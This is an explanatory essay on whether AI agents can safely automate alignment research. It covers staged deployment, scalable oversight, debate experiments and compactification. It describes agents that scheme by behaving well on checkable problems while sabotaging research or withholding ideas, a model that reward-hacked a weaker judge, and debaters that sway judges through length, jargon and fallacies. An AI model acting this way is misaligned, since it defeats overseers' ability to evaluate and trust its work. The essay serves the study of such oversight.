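A company can still release a model in stages, first to its own staff and then to a few customers. This works well for catching false refund claims, since customers complain when their money doesn't arrive. It works less well for catching scheming, because a model waiting for an opportunity to do harm could behave well at every stage until it had one.

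How serious the problem is depends partly on how similar successive models are. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, the current model's record is fairly good evidence about the next one. After a large jump in capability, the director has to rely much more on research that may not carry over to the new model. The note identifies how smoothly models improve and how far today's safety findings generalise as sources of disagreement about whether automated safety research can keep up.

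### Starting with research that people can test

Carlsmith takes these problems seriously but still sees a real chance of automating safety research. The first goal in Carlsmith's plan is an AI system that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Its work should be much easier to judge than a superintelligence's.

The plan depends on how people can evaluate different kinds of research. Sometimes they only have to check whether a number went up. In ordinary science they can also run experiments, test predictions and check the mathematics, and they have a good record of telling what is right. Carlsmith calls the rest conceptual research, which includes philosophy, predictions about the distant future and overall safety strategies. No test is available when people need one, so they have to judge this research by thinking and arguing, and their record of getting it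 right is much weaker.

A lot of safety research is ordinary science. For example, researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in other ways. Carlsmith thinks that such work has advantages over biology, because researchers can examine and change any part of a model, and their experiments run at computer speed. The plan has three steps:

1. Have agents do large amounts of safety research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods.
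2. Use that research to improve oversight. This includes scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people to evaluate work that they couldn't evaluate well alone, and better ways to study the agents themselves.
3. Use the improved oversight to evaluate conceptual research, and automate that too.

This may sound circular, since people seem to need to do conceptual research before they can build agents that do it. Carlsmith replies that people could build an AI system that does physics without first doing much physics themselves. Similarly, they may be able to find out how agents generalise and which oversight methods work mostly through experiments.

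People judge work partly by what they know about its source, so it matters to study the agents themselves. A detailed, consistent alibi is much weaker evidence if the suspect could easily have invented it. To study an AI agent, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on problems they can't check. They could also use tools that read a model's internal activity to see whether it is trying to do the task properly.

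Bowkis and colleagues object that good results on a test show only how a model behaves in that setting. Researchers cannot directly measure whether the good behaviour carries over to the hardest problems if nobody can evaluate those problems. They agree with Carlsmith that a better understanding of how models generalise would help. But deciding when that understanding was good enough would be another fuzzy judgement.

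Scheming would make this much worse, because a scheming agent could behave well on every problem that people can check. It could also sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas. Carlsmith therefore treats detecting and preventing scheming as an especially important part of evaluating the agents. A director needs good evidence that the current agents aren't scheming before relying on those agents' evidence that their successors aren't.

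The plan still requires a final judgement about whether the system is safe. Carlsmith accepts that even the case for the first automated researchers is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an estimate of the risk. He is cautiously optimistic that this won't take major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Engineers make similar judgements about aircraft and nuclear plants, although they have past accidents to learn from. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, adds that philosophy, especially ethics, might be harder to evaluate than other conceptual research.

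### Conceptual work inside ordinary science

One objection to the plan is that ordinary science also depends on conceptual work that is hard to check. A critic of Carlsmith's essay gave an example from neuroscience. Some sources put the time brain cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals at about 1 millisecond, and others put it at about 10. Repeating both experiments would probably give the same two numbers. The critic suspects that the shorter time is how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells. More data of the same kind won't reveal this, so someone has to notice that the experiment may be measuring the wrong thing. Some safety experiments probably have the same flaw.

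Carlsmith answers that research is conceptual, in his sense, because of how people can evaluate it, not because of the kind of thinking that went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that people could test. Likewise, once somebody suggests that the chemical is drifting away, a neuroscientist can design an experiment to test that.

This is a good answer for ideas that somebody has already suggested. The critic replied that people can usually check an agent's claim that a paper is missing an important idea, but not its claim that nothing is missing. A safety assessment depends heavily on the second kind of claim, because it has to cover every serious way the model could be dangerous.

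Carlsmith points out that many other fields have trouble evaluating AI work, so companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem. He accepts that the stakes differ, since a company loses some money and time if its agents overlook a good idea for making models faster, but may not get a second chance if they overlook a danger.

### Splitting the judgement into parts

Scalable oversight often starts by splitting a hard question into easier ones. The director could ask how relevant a particular experiment is to whether the next model is scheming, instead of asking whether the model is safe. Experts may disagree about the narrower question too. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often the parts are easier to judge in safety research. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could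 evaluate new work in string theory, however finely the task was divided.

Combining the answers is also difficult because the parts overlap. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineers have proposed for this purpose. These diagrams show which claims depend on which, with probabilities attached. For the ten papers, the diagram would show that all ten depend on one assumption, so the director would know to have that assumption checked first.

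A diagram of the assumptions behind the results could save a lot of reading. If 300 results depended on 12 main assumptions, examining them at 10 hours each would take an expert 120 hours, while reading all 300 results would take 450 hours. But the diagram can include only the assumptions that someone has noticed, and the results would still need to be checked separately.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. Proponents hope that the truth is easier to defend, because each side can expose the other's mistakes.

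The evidence for this is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false claim on an unfamiliar scientific topic. About half of them started with a false belief about it. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they still chose the false claim 42% of the time. Hearing from a single AI adviser didn't help. A weighted vote among several people was right 65.3% of the time.

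Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%. That drop may have been due to chance.

Rhetoric can also mislead people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that tactics such as jargon, padding and logical fallacies moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The 369 participants judged who was guilty in short detective stories. The experimenters kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt at manipulation may have a smaller effect. However, agents that learned to win debates would also keep the tactics that worked.

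Training models through debate has had more encouraging results, at least in mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve problems and used a weaker model to judge the solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, up from 72.6% without one, and held up much better as training continued. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

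But the critic could also fool the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the experimenters limited it to 150 words. They had the correct answers, so they could measure how well the judge was doing. A director who used debate to decide whether a model was safe wouldn't have correct answers to compare with the judge's decisions.

Oversight also gets harder as the gap in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues that compared oversight methods in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the system being overseen became stronger.

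Bowkis and colleagues have a more basic concern. Debate works best when a claim follows from a chain of logical steps, because a debater can point to the step that fails. A safety assessment weighs many uncertain and overlapping pieces of evidence, and may have no single bad step. A debater could point out the assumption that the ten papers share, which would be very useful. But the judge would still have to decide whether the chance that it is false is 10% or 0.1%, and two persuasive arguments may not settle that.

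### Testing oversight on finished research

People can test an oversight method on questions that already have answers. Carlsmith suggests taking string theory results that are not in an AI system's training data and asking physicists from other fields to reproduce them with its help. If they got 90% right with debate and 60% without, debate would probably be worth using. For philosophy, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in arguments and see whether people who had missed them could find them with AI help. For forecasting, they could ask about events that happened after the model's training data ends, or build a small simulated society and predict what it will do.

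Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests. One gives agents the notes and code from a finished project and compares how well they and human researchers continue it. In another, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with the help of other agents. This would show which kinds of error get past which kinds of review.

These tests are worth running because they can reveal that a method doesn't work before anyone relies on it. A good result is harder to interpret, because questions with agreed answers are often ones people can judge. A method could do well on them and still fail on a safety assessment.

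### Compressing the research

The director could also ask for less to read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a method they call compactification, in which an agent produces a few new research outputs that capture what the whole collection has shown. A separate agent reads only the new outputs and tries to predict the conclusions of the original research. Better predictions earn a higher score.

For example, an agent might condense 500 outputs into five papers. Suppose a second agent could correctly predict 60% of the original conclusions without reading anything, and 90% after reading the five papers. The papers would have captured three quarters of what it could not predict without them. An expert who spent 12 hours on each paper could review all five in 60 hours, compared with 750 hours for the 500 outputs. Having fewer papers to combine would also make overlaps easier to spot.

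The score measures how well the five papers reproduce the original conclusions, which may be wrong. If all 500 outputs rely on a false assumption, even the best summary will rely on it. However, an expert who reads five papers closely may be more likely to question that assumption than one who has to read all 500 outputs.
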